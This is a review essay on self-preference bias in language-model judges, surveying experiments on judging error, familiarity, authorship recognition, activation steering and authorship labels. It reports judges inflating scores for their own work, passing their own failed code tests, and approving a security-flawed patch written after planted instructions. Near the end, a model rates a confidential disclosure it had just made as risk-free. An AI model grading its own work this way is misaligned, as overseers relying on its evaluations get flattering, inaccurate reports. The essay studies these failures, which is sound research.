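On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chatbot, Qwen2.5-32B gave an average vote of 22.3% to the 873 of its own answers that were worse than the reference. Subtracting its average vote for other models' losing answers left 11.9 points, so that average must have been 22.3 − 11.9 = 10.4%. (The match with the overall 10.4% is a coincidence.) The control accounts for slightly less than half of this judge's unearned self-preference, and the judge's average vote for a bad answer was about twice as high when the answer was its own.

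The other Qwen2.5 models that took this test show a pattern. The middle column of figures comes from the same subtraction.

| Judge | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

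The smallest model seems to be choosing at random, or always picking whichever answer comes first, which also averages 50% over the two orders. Larger models are better at rejecting both their own bad answers and those of other models, but they improve more on other models' answers. This is compatible with the finding in *Beyond the Surface* that larger models have a smaller overall gap. A larger model writes fewer losing answers and picks them less often, so its overall gap shrinks even as the difference in the last column grows.

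The 7B row pools five rivals, while the other rows use only Llama-3.1-70B. The 7B model's difference against that rival alone is 3.3, so the trend holds. The remainder on MMLU also rises steadily through the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B. The rise is uneven in maths and programming, where some figures come from a few dozen cases or fewer. Size can't be the only factor, since two Llama models with 70 billion parameters have remainders of 7.3 and 23.3 points on MMLU.

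The self-preference that remains after the control in more capable models may be favouritism, but it could also come from judging error. Suppose a judge answered C when the correct answer was D, and arrives at C again 80% of the time when it grades. It will vote for its own answer 80% of the time. Suppose also that half of the other models' wrong answers are C, which the judge votes for 80% of the time, and half are B, which it judges implausible and votes for 10% of the time. Its average vote for other models' wrong answers is then 45%. Subtracting this from 80% leaves 35 points of apparent self-preference, even though the judge ignores who wrote each answer. If stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to repeat them when grading, this remainder would grow with capability.

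Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by repeating the maths, MMLU and programming comparisons with only the stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The average remainder was then zero or negative for eight of the eleven judges. It was about 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. These estimates are rough (Llama-3.3-70B's was only 4 points with all the stand-ins), but all three are several times their standard errors. A shared wrong answer doesn't fully explain why these three judges prefer their own answers, so they must also be responding to how the answer is written or argued.

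### Judging choices that have no written style

Chae and colleagues tested whether current models favour their own work when it contains none of their own writing. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose the 20 sentences it thought most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. The ten models then scored every selection three times from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made it. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

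Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi K2.6's selections among the best. Two judges scored their own selections clearly lower than the others', Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.90.

Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that adjusts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. After these adjustments, judges scored their own selections 0.181 points higher on average. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their scores on two neighbouring numbers. Without these two judges, the average fell to 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

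A judge that can't tell strong work from weak can appear biased toward its own output, for much the same reason as the coin-tossing judge. If it gives nearly everything a 6, it also gives its own weak selections a 6, which looks too high once the analysis adjusts for their weakness.

Dropping two judges after seeing their scores might look selective, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten, letting the size of the effect vary by judge. The average was again 0.181, but the interval now included zero, running from −0.08 to 0.44. The effect also varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence of a bias that judges share, though some may well favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

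The task is also unusual, and no one has checked the scoring scheme against human opinion. More importantly, removing written style removes much of what a judge might use to recognise its own work, or might like about it. The result counts against the idea that judges favour their own output whatever its form, but it is weaker evidence about essays, code and chatbot answers, where a model's style is present.

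### The case that some judges still favour themselves

Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists, and their results include clear cases of it on MMLU and AlpacaEval. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add evidence from 20 mostly newer models. They compared only answers of nearly equal quality, so that a judge would rarely have a good reason to prefer its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests on a scale from 0 to 10, and the study treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 of each other.

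Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a vote for its own answer counted only if it picked that answer both times. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues used pairs in which neither answer was the judge's, designated one answer as the target, and recorded how often the judge picked it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 57% and 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in only 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three did neither.

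General incompetence doesn't explain the two largest cases of self-preference. When one answer was much better than the other, LongCat-Flash-Chat identified it 87% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 82% of the time. How well a model wrote also had no clear relationship to how much it favoured itself. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3-0324, wrote very good answers and had almost no bias.

Nothing in Yang and colleagues' experiment supports their description of self-preference as strategic in the judges they call "Machiavellian", those that discriminate well and still favour themselves. The baseline treats each answer in a pair as the target in turn, so it should come to about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order, but not for a judge that likes a certain style and also writes in it. LongCat-Flash-Chat's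 answers may also have had merits that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed.

Even so, a difference of 31 points is large, and the judging-error view does not readily explain it. The view is persuasive for the average judge, and especially for weak judges, but much less so for certain strong ones.

### What this means for the charge of motive

If a judge accepts a control model's bad answers about as readily as its own, its measured self-preference can be explained without a motive, because the judge gains nothing from the other model's success. Many judges also err against themselves. Nine models in the Yang experiment leaned away from their own answers, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

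The control accounts for the possibility that uncertainty leads to motivated reasoning, as it does in people, who flatter themselves most when the facts are vague. The judge faces the same hard question in both comparisons, so a judge that used its uncertainty to favor itself would vote for its own bad answer more often than for another model's. Most of the smaller judges did not show this pattern.

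In all of these experiments, however, the judge saw the answers without names. A judge that can't tell which answer is its own can't deliberately favor it, so a blind test could miss a motive that would operate once the judge knew. Chae and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since scores shifted when they told the judges which selections were supposedly their own.

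The self-preference that judging error doesn't explain doesn't establish a motive either. Replacing one model's answer with another's changes the wording as well as the author. When Llama-3.3-70B prefers its own wrong answer to the same wrong answer from another model, it may have recognised its own work, or it may just rate its own wording as more convincing.

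## The view that judges prefer what is familiar

On the familiarity view, a judge overrates text it finds unsurprising, whoever wrote it. A judge's own text is usually less surprising to it than other text, so the judge picks its own text more often as a by-product. This could explain why some strong judges prefer their own wrong answer to the same wrong answer in another model's words.

Under the perplexity formula given earlier, a four-token phrase has a perplexity of 2 if the judge gives each token a probability of 1/2. If the judge instead gave the last token a probability of 1/32, the perplexity would be 4. One unlikely token can therefore double the perplexity of a short phrase. A judge with different training might give that token a much higher probability, so a text's perplexity depends on the model used to calculate it.

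### How Wataoka and colleagues tested it

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models and vote for the better one. For each pair, they calculated how poorly the judge model predicted each reply, given the user's request, and took the difference. They then grouped the pairs by that difference and, in each group, counted how often the judge and the human voters chose the first reply.

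The human votes are needed because low-perplexity text may simply be better. A garbled reply has high perplexity for any competent model, and people dislike it. If judges and people favoured low-perplexity replies equally, quality could explain both preferences. But four of the six open models in the main test (two versions of Vicuna, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models in a follow-up.

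To separate familiarity from authorship, Wataoka and colleagues compared pairs that included the judge's own reply with pairs that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, every judge except dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b chose another model's reply about as often as it would have chosen its own. Every judge also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own replies than to other models' replies. Together, these two patterns would produce self-preference even in a judge that could not identify its own replies.

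Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the largest bias in their study, and this leaves a large gap in the evidence. They also couldn't test the Llama models on their own replies, because the dataset contained none. One judge they did test, Oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit the view well. It favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and it assigned lower perplexity to its own text than to other models' text. Yet its self-preference score was slightly negative, so something else must have offset its preference for familiar text.

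Wataoka and colleagues suggest a somewhat different explanation for GPT-4's preference. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, and then gave the list. GPT-3.5 gave only the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred that reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues think that advanced models may reward replies that follow the policies they learned, such as stating their limits first. Lehr and colleagues likewise raised the possibility that a model writes in the style it judges to be good. Such a model would also assign low perplexity to its own replies, so a correlation with perplexity can't show whether it prefers them because they are familiar or because they are in that style.

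### The mere-exposure effect in people

People also come to like what they have met before. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude to it. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person could perceive it. Part of his evidence was that common words tend to have more pleasant meanings than rare ones. As Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* points out, this could be because people talk more about things they like. Zajonc avoided this problem by also using nonsense words and symbols and controlling how often people saw each one. People rated the ones they had seen more often more favourably.

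In the experiment most relevant to judges, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) showed people irregular octagons for about a thousandth of a second each. They then showed pairs of octagons, one old and one new, for a second, and asked people which one they liked more and which one they had seen before. People did no better than chance at identifying the old octagon, but they tended to like it more (*Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*). If a judge works similarly, it could favour its own text even when it can't tell which text it wrote.

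Researchers disagree about whether exposure increases liking without awareness. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, used a different method to keep images out of awareness and checked on every trial that it had worked. Exposure increased liking only when people had been aware of the image. The general effect of exposure on liking is well established. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found it across many kinds of material.

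Familiarity can also affect how people see themselves. In 1977 Theodore Mita, Marshall Dermer and Jeffrey Knight photographed students and printed each portrait twice, once normally and once reversed. The students tended to prefer the reversed print, which shows the face they see in the mirror, while their friends tended to prefer the normal one. If the students had simply chosen the more flattering print, their friends would have had no reason to prefer the other. Both groups tended to prefer the version they saw most often, so the students' preference need not have involved a wish to think well of themselves.

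Psychologists disagree about why exposure leads to liking. The best-known explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. According to *Sounds easy, looks nice*, easy processing causes a mild pleasure, which people attribute to the thing itself. Zajonc rejected this explanation in his 2001 review, *Mere Exposure*, and suggested that people learn to like a thing because nothing bad happens when they meet it. *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect* raises another difficulty. People don't pick the familiar item when asked which one they dislike, as they should if they merely mistook ease of processing for an answer to whatever question they had been asked.

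### How far the comparison with people goes

The human experiments show that a preference can favour what is one's own without being about oneself, and that it may not require recognition. Both points apply to judges, but the familiarity has a different cause. People in these experiments had seen the particular octagon or face before, whereas a judge can find a completely new answer unsurprising because its training made it expect text of that kind. Reading the answer does not train the judge further, so it will find the same answer just as unsurprising in its next conversation.

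A closer human parallel is the preference for typical examples, which *Old Proverbs in New Skins* describes alongside the mere-exposure effect. People often prefer more typical members of a category, even ones they haven't encountered before. A model's own answer is roughly a typical answer by that model's standards.

In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues analysed 81 articles and found that people like things more with repeated exposure at first, but later like them less. A judge that keeps no memory between conversations can't become bored with its own style in this way.

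The fluency explanation is even harder to apply to language models. A standard language model does the same amount of computation for each token, whether or not it expected that token, so low perplexity means that the text was predictable, not that it took less work to process. Wataoka and colleagues propose instead that training reduces perplexity on the kinds of text a model sees, so high-perplexity text probably comes from subjects the model understands poorly. A judge that gives such text a low score may do so because it doesn't understand it. This error would favour familiar text, but it wouldn't require the judge to find familiar text pleasant.

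Zajonc's evidence is also stronger, because he decided how often people saw each symbol and could therefore tell that exposure caused the liking. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity without changing it, and low-perplexity replies may differ from others in many ways that appeal to a judge.

### Favouring relatives, and favouring models in general

If familiarity causes self-preference, a judge should also favour other models that write as it does. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw an answer it had written.

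A judge might favour its own model family because that family writes better answers, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges scored the same family. Each comparison divided one point between two answers. Qwen's answers earned an average of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three judges. Yi's earned 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both gaps are 7.6 percentage points, although Qwen's answers scored much higher overall. All four families scored higher with their own judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

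Awuni and colleagues also measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Being from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before they adjusted for this probability and by about 12% afterwards. Measured in log-odds, the family effect shrank by 61%.

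This does not mean that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because, as Awuni and colleagues acknowledge, shared training could make a family's answers both more predictable to its judge and closer to that judge's standard for a good answer. Still, real differences in quality are unlikely to explain the family effect, which was just as large after adjusting for human graders' verdicts on a smaller set of answers.

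A result in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) fits the view less well. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he says the question bears on its business.

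Żatuchin then tested whether each model liked its own descriptions more than expected, given how popular they were with all the models and how much that model liked model-written text in general. Across the three kinds of description, the models' extra preference for their own was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would very probably have detected an effect of five points or more, but could easily have missed one of three.

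A preference for familiar text could explain why models prefer one another's writing to people's. But if a model's own writing is the least surprising to it, the model should prefer that writing most of all. The model that wrote a set of descriptions was also the one that chose them most often in only 4 of 15 cases. Other models' descriptions may have been almost as unsurprising to each model as its own. Żatuchin did not measure perplexity, so the experiment can't show whether they were. The models are also old, the newest dating from 2024.

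He found a larger extra preference, of 14.8 points, in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. A passage that a model wrote itself repeats the answer the model would already give, so relying on it may just be a form of repetition. This resembles the judge that repeats its own mistake when grading, and it would happen even if the model had no preference for its own wording.

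Other results suggest that perplexity only partly explains a judge's preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it, which account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

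The nine judges that disfavored their own answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues are harder for this view to explain. If a model's own text is nearly always the most familiar to it, a preference for the familiar can't by itself make the model mark that text down. Some other preference must have outweighed it in these judges, as in oasst-pythia-12b.

In a blind experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges did not reliably favour their own selections of story elements. Chae and colleagues argue that this result also counts against the familiarity view, because each model had a distinctive pattern of choices that should have been familiar to it. But a text's predictability to a model depends mostly on its wording, and the models had written none of the wording here, so the familiarity view would predict little or no self-preference.

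### A direct test with yes-or-no criteria

A better test compares a judge's own output with other output that is equally predictable to the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) made this comparison in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, as part of a larger study of rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. The judge decides whether a single answer meets each criterion, such as "contains no commas", rather than choosing the better of two answers.

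Twelve models wrote answers and graded them on three benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows simple instructions like the one about commas, and LiveCodeBench tests whether the programs it writes work. A program can determine the correct verdict for both. HealthBench contains medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many of these criteria are matters of opinion, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the correct verdict.

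Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of the criteria failed by model $G$ that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. The study's main measure is

$$R = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over models } G \text{ outside the judge's family}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge wrongly passes its own failures at the same rate as those of unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these (38%) as passed. It did the same for only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures on average, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. On IFEval, where the criteria are easy to check, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

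GPT-5 rarely fails a test, so its failures may be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tests that both had failed, and GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to excuse its own failure. Judging error is still possible, since GPT-5 may have repeated its own mistake when grading.

GPT-oss-120B's verdicts are harder to explain by favouritism towards itself, because it was even more lenient towards GPT-5's programs (a ratio of 9.0) than towards its own. Familiarity could explain this if the two models write similar code, but it may also be that GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot.

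On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it scored itself about 4.6 points higher out of 100 than its general leniency would predict. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 extra points. The two Llama models, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, judged their own output more strictly than that of others. These figures probably understate the bias of some judges, because the panel that set the correct verdicts included models from their own families. GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 when its family was removed from the panel. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that described a fault, and in conversations about communication or emergency referrals.

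On IFEval, judges favoured their own answers much more when they compared two answers directly than when they judged a single answer against criteria. A majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio measuring bias towards GPT-5's programs on LiveCodeBench from 20 to about 4. Asking GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason for longer on IFEval did not reduce their self-preference.

To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, Pombal and colleagues calculated perplexities for the nine judges whose weights are public. For each judge, they divided all twelve models' outputs into quarters by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each quarter. If low perplexity fully explains self-preference, the ratio should be 1 when a judge's own output is compared only with equally unsurprising output. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and compared the ratio for its own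 outputs that it recognised with the ratio for those it didn't.

| | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own outputs the judge recognised | Own outputs it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the ratio stayed above 1 in the lowest-perplexity quarter. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity doesn't fully explain the preference. The excess over 1 is tiny on HealthBench. It is larger on LiveCodeBench, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.10 to 2.61. The other quarters can't be used to test the explanation because a judge's own outputs seldom fell into them.

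Matching outputs by quarter is also coarse. A judge's own work makes up about a twelfth of all the outputs, so it could fit entirely within the least surprising third of the lowest quarter. The judge's own programs would then still be more familiar to it than their competitors, and familiarity could explain a ratio of 1.48. Matching each output with one of nearly identical perplexity would be a much stronger test.

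Length is another possible influence. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are harder to check, so the difference may again be partly due to judging error.

The difference between recognised and unrecognised outputs is large on LiveCodeBench, moderate on HealthBench and slight on IFEval. This might be because judges favour what they recognise as their own. Alternatively, a judge may recognise its own output partly because that output is so predictable, in which case familiarity would cause both the recognition and the favour. Approval could also lead to recognition. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to judge attractive faces as familiar. Similarly,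 a judge that thinks a program works might be more likely to recognise it as its own.

Neither comparison included GPT-5, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities aren't public. The study by Wataoka and colleagues similarly did not test GPT-4.

### Familiarity and motive

A preference for familiar text helps the judge's own answers, but it also helps any model that writes similarly. The familiarity view predicts that a judge will vote for a rival's answer when it finds that answer less surprising than its own, which a self-interested judge would not do. Most of the judges in Wataoka and colleagues' main test behaved as this view predicts, treating unsurprising text much the same whether or not they had written it.

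If judges prefer text because it is familiar, telling a judge that it wrote a text should not change the score, since the words stay the same. This prediction is the view's weakest point, because the judges in Chae and colleagues' second experiment gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Familiarity can't explain that shift, though it may still explain self-preference in judges that receive no such label.

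These experiments gave the judge nothing to win or lose, so they provide no direct evidence about stakes. The view predicts that a stake would have no effect. It also predicts that predictable wording would count in an answer's favour whichever verdict resulted. This would bias how the judge weighs the evidence, but the judge would not be adjusting that bias to reach a conclusion it wants.

Researchers could also test this view by changing familiarity directly. If they trained a judge further on a rival model's writing until that writing was less surprising to the judge than its own earlier answers, the view predicts that the judge would begin to prefer the rival's answers, even if their quality had not changed.

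## The view that judges favour what they take to be their own work

The authorship view can explain why some judges change their scores when only the stated author changes, which familiarity can't explain. A judge might take an item to be its own because it recognises its own writing, reads a label naming it as the author, or finds the item in the part of a conversation where its own replies appear.

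### Recognising one's own summaries

The view goes back to an experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise them. They then showed each model its own summary beside another of the same article and asked, in separate prompts, which one was better and which one it had written.

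GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were best at distinguishing their summaries from those written by people, and Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its own from the GPT models'. Recognition was harder when the models were shown only one summary. GPT-4 then rarely identified itself as the author, even when it was, while GPT-3.5's average confidence that it had written a summary was above 75% regardless of the author.

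Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both did so more than 90% of the time. Their self-preference also rose, roughly linearly with recognition across the different versions of the models. Training on one collection of articles increased recognition and self-preference on the other collection too.

Training might have produced this pattern by improving the models' summaries, making them both easier to recognise and more attractive. But judges chose the trained models' summaries over the original ones only 46% of the time on average. The training procedure could also have had side effects, so Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They also trained one version to always answer "1" and another to answer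 at random. The results for all these versions fell on the same line.

The last two versions add little evidence. A model that always answers "1", or answers at random, scores 50% on both questions once the researchers average over the two orders, whether or not recognition causes preference. The versions trained on length, vowels and readability are more informative, but their results have two possible explanations. Recognition may have driven preference in them too, or some general skill at comparing texts may have driven both.

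### Doubts about cause and effect

Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence as initial. They had no independent measure of which summary was better, and they tested only summarisation. They also point out that their training changed a model's general ability to recognise its work, which doesn't establish that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary as its own. Recognition and preference did tend to agree on individual summaries, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.82. Recognition training strengthened this agreement in GPT-3.5, but not consistently in Llama 2.

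Another doubt is that the models may simply have carried a habit over from training. They learned to answer with the number of their own summary when shown two, and the preference question shows the same two summaries and asks for the same kind of answer. None of the unrelated tasks tests for this, because none of them taught a model to pick its own summary.

Preference might also cause apparent recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write "security questions", whose answers should let a model identify itself. All ten models answered them without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. Some models did very well on certain questions, often because their answers had a distinctive opening or format, but none recognised itself consistently.

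Weaker models tended to mistake stronger models' answers for their own. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. The models made much the same choices when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer was better instead of which was their own. A model that can't identify its own answer apparently claims the one it judges best, which would make recognition and preference rise together even if recognition didn't affect preference. This can't explain the results for the trained models in the summary experiment, though, because they did identify their own work.

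Panickssery and colleagues suggested disguising individual texts as a better test. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, did this by replacing just two words with synonyms. This made judges, especially stronger ones, worse at recognising their own answers. It also made judges less likely to choose their own answer when it was the worse one. Both the authorship view and the familiarity view predict this result, since a word that the judge would not have chosen also makes the text less predictable. The rubric-based study by Pombal and colleagues doesn't distinguish between the two views either.

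### What the models' activations add

Researchers can test causes more directly by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Some concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers. Steering means adding more of that direction, which should make the model behave as though the concept applied more strongly.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found such a direction for authorship. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the summary experiments.) They averaged the difference in activations between the model's text and a person's text across 290 pairs whose authors the model had identified correctly. When they added this direction in the middle layers, the model claimed to have written almost any text. When they subtracted it, the model denied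 writing nearly every text, including its own. Removing the direction altogether reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%.

Applying the direction only to the words of a text as the model read them also tended to make the model treat that text as its own. The direction therefore affects how the model reads a text as well as what it answers.

Perplexity explained little of this. The model's own texts had lower perplexity than people's, which could have helped it tell them apart, but the correlation between perplexity and the model's answers was never above 0.16. In this model, then, recognition does not seem to be just familiarity.

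However, the traits the model recognised may not have been very specific to its own writing. After Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's but could hardly tell it from other chat models'. The texts that most strongly activated the direction were cheerful and conversational, as chat models' replies tend to be. Ackerman and Panickssery also didn't ask the model which text was better, so they showed that the direction controls claims of authorship, but not whether it affects scores.

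In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) looked more closely at which text a model judges to be its own. Developers train a chat model to play a character, usually called the Assistant, and users can ask it to play others. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model, now as the plain Assistant, then judged whether it had written each summary. It had written all of them, but on average it put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 0.89 and the pirate's at 0.05.

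The more a character changed the model's activations from their usual state as the Assistant, the less readily the Assistant claimed that character's work as its own (a correlation of −0.88). The model also denied writing famous texts that it had memorised, even though they were highly predictable to it. It seems to judge whether the Assistant would have written the text, which is different from judging whether the text is predictable or whether this model produced it.

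The Assistant affected which summaries the model claimed even when the model was playing another character. As the pirate, it readily claimed the dragon's summaries (0.97), but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's much less readily (0.30). For distinctive characters like these, the best predictor of whether the model claimed a summary was how much more predictable the summary was to the character than to the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant, and none predicted the claims as well across the distinctive characters. Most of this evidence is correlational, but G. also steered the model along a direction related to its uncertainty. Steering only on the words before a summary raised the probability the model gave to having written a person's summary from 0.16 to 0.71. The context around a text can therefore change whether a model claims it, even if the text stays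 the same.

None of these experiments measured preference. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the model's activations that controls self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three outside models decided which summary was better. The researchers built one steering direction from the difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts. Steering with it reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly chosen its own summary.

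The same steering also reversed about 90% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary, but only about 20% of those in which it had rightly chosen the rival's. So the steering mostly made the judge vote for the other summary, whichever was better. A second method, which learned the direction by optimisation, did somewhat better without authorship labels, but it still reversed about half of the correct verdicts. Further training corrected only 49% of the biased verdicts but left around 90% of the correct ones unchanged. The experiment shows that researchers can push a judge away from its own work, but not that the judge had favoured this work because it recognised it.

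### When a label changes the score

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues avoided the problem of recognition by telling judges who had made each item, sometimes falsely. The items were again sets of 20 ready-made story elements. For each of the ten judges, they found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know who had made them. One selection in each pair was the judge's own and the other was another model's. The judge then scored every selection under both labels, one selection at a time. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

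| | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had marked its own selections down in the blind experiment.

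Compared with their blind scores, six judges scored "own" selections higher and "other" selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label took away about 0.28, so nearly two-thirds of the gap came from the "other" label. The judges may have marked down rivals in particular, or language models in general. A third label, such as "a human editor", would have helped to separate these possibilities.

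Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten to make their style more uniform. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A judge that only wanted its own work to look good would have no reason to lower the feasibility score. Perhaps the label made the proposals seem bolder and therefore harder to carry out.

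### Actions a model has just taken

Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate actions such as code patches and the handling of emails. They kept each action the same but changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other two conditions, the action appeared as the model's own work. In one, the model produced and rated the action in a single reply. In the other, the action appeared in an earlier reply from the model, and the user then asked for a rating.

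Models generally rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own, and every model did so in at least some settings. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve a patch with a security weakness when the patch appeared as its own. The model had written the patch after following unsafe instructions planted in the code. In another setting, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction also occurred, but were five to ten times rarer.

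The judges also became worse at telling good patches from bad ones. Khullar and colleagues checked patches against software tests and measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, this figure fell from a baseline of 99% to 92% if the patch was in an earlier reply, and to 89% if the patch and the rating were in the same reply. It fell mainly because GPT-5 rated faulty patches higher. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias in its ratings of risk.

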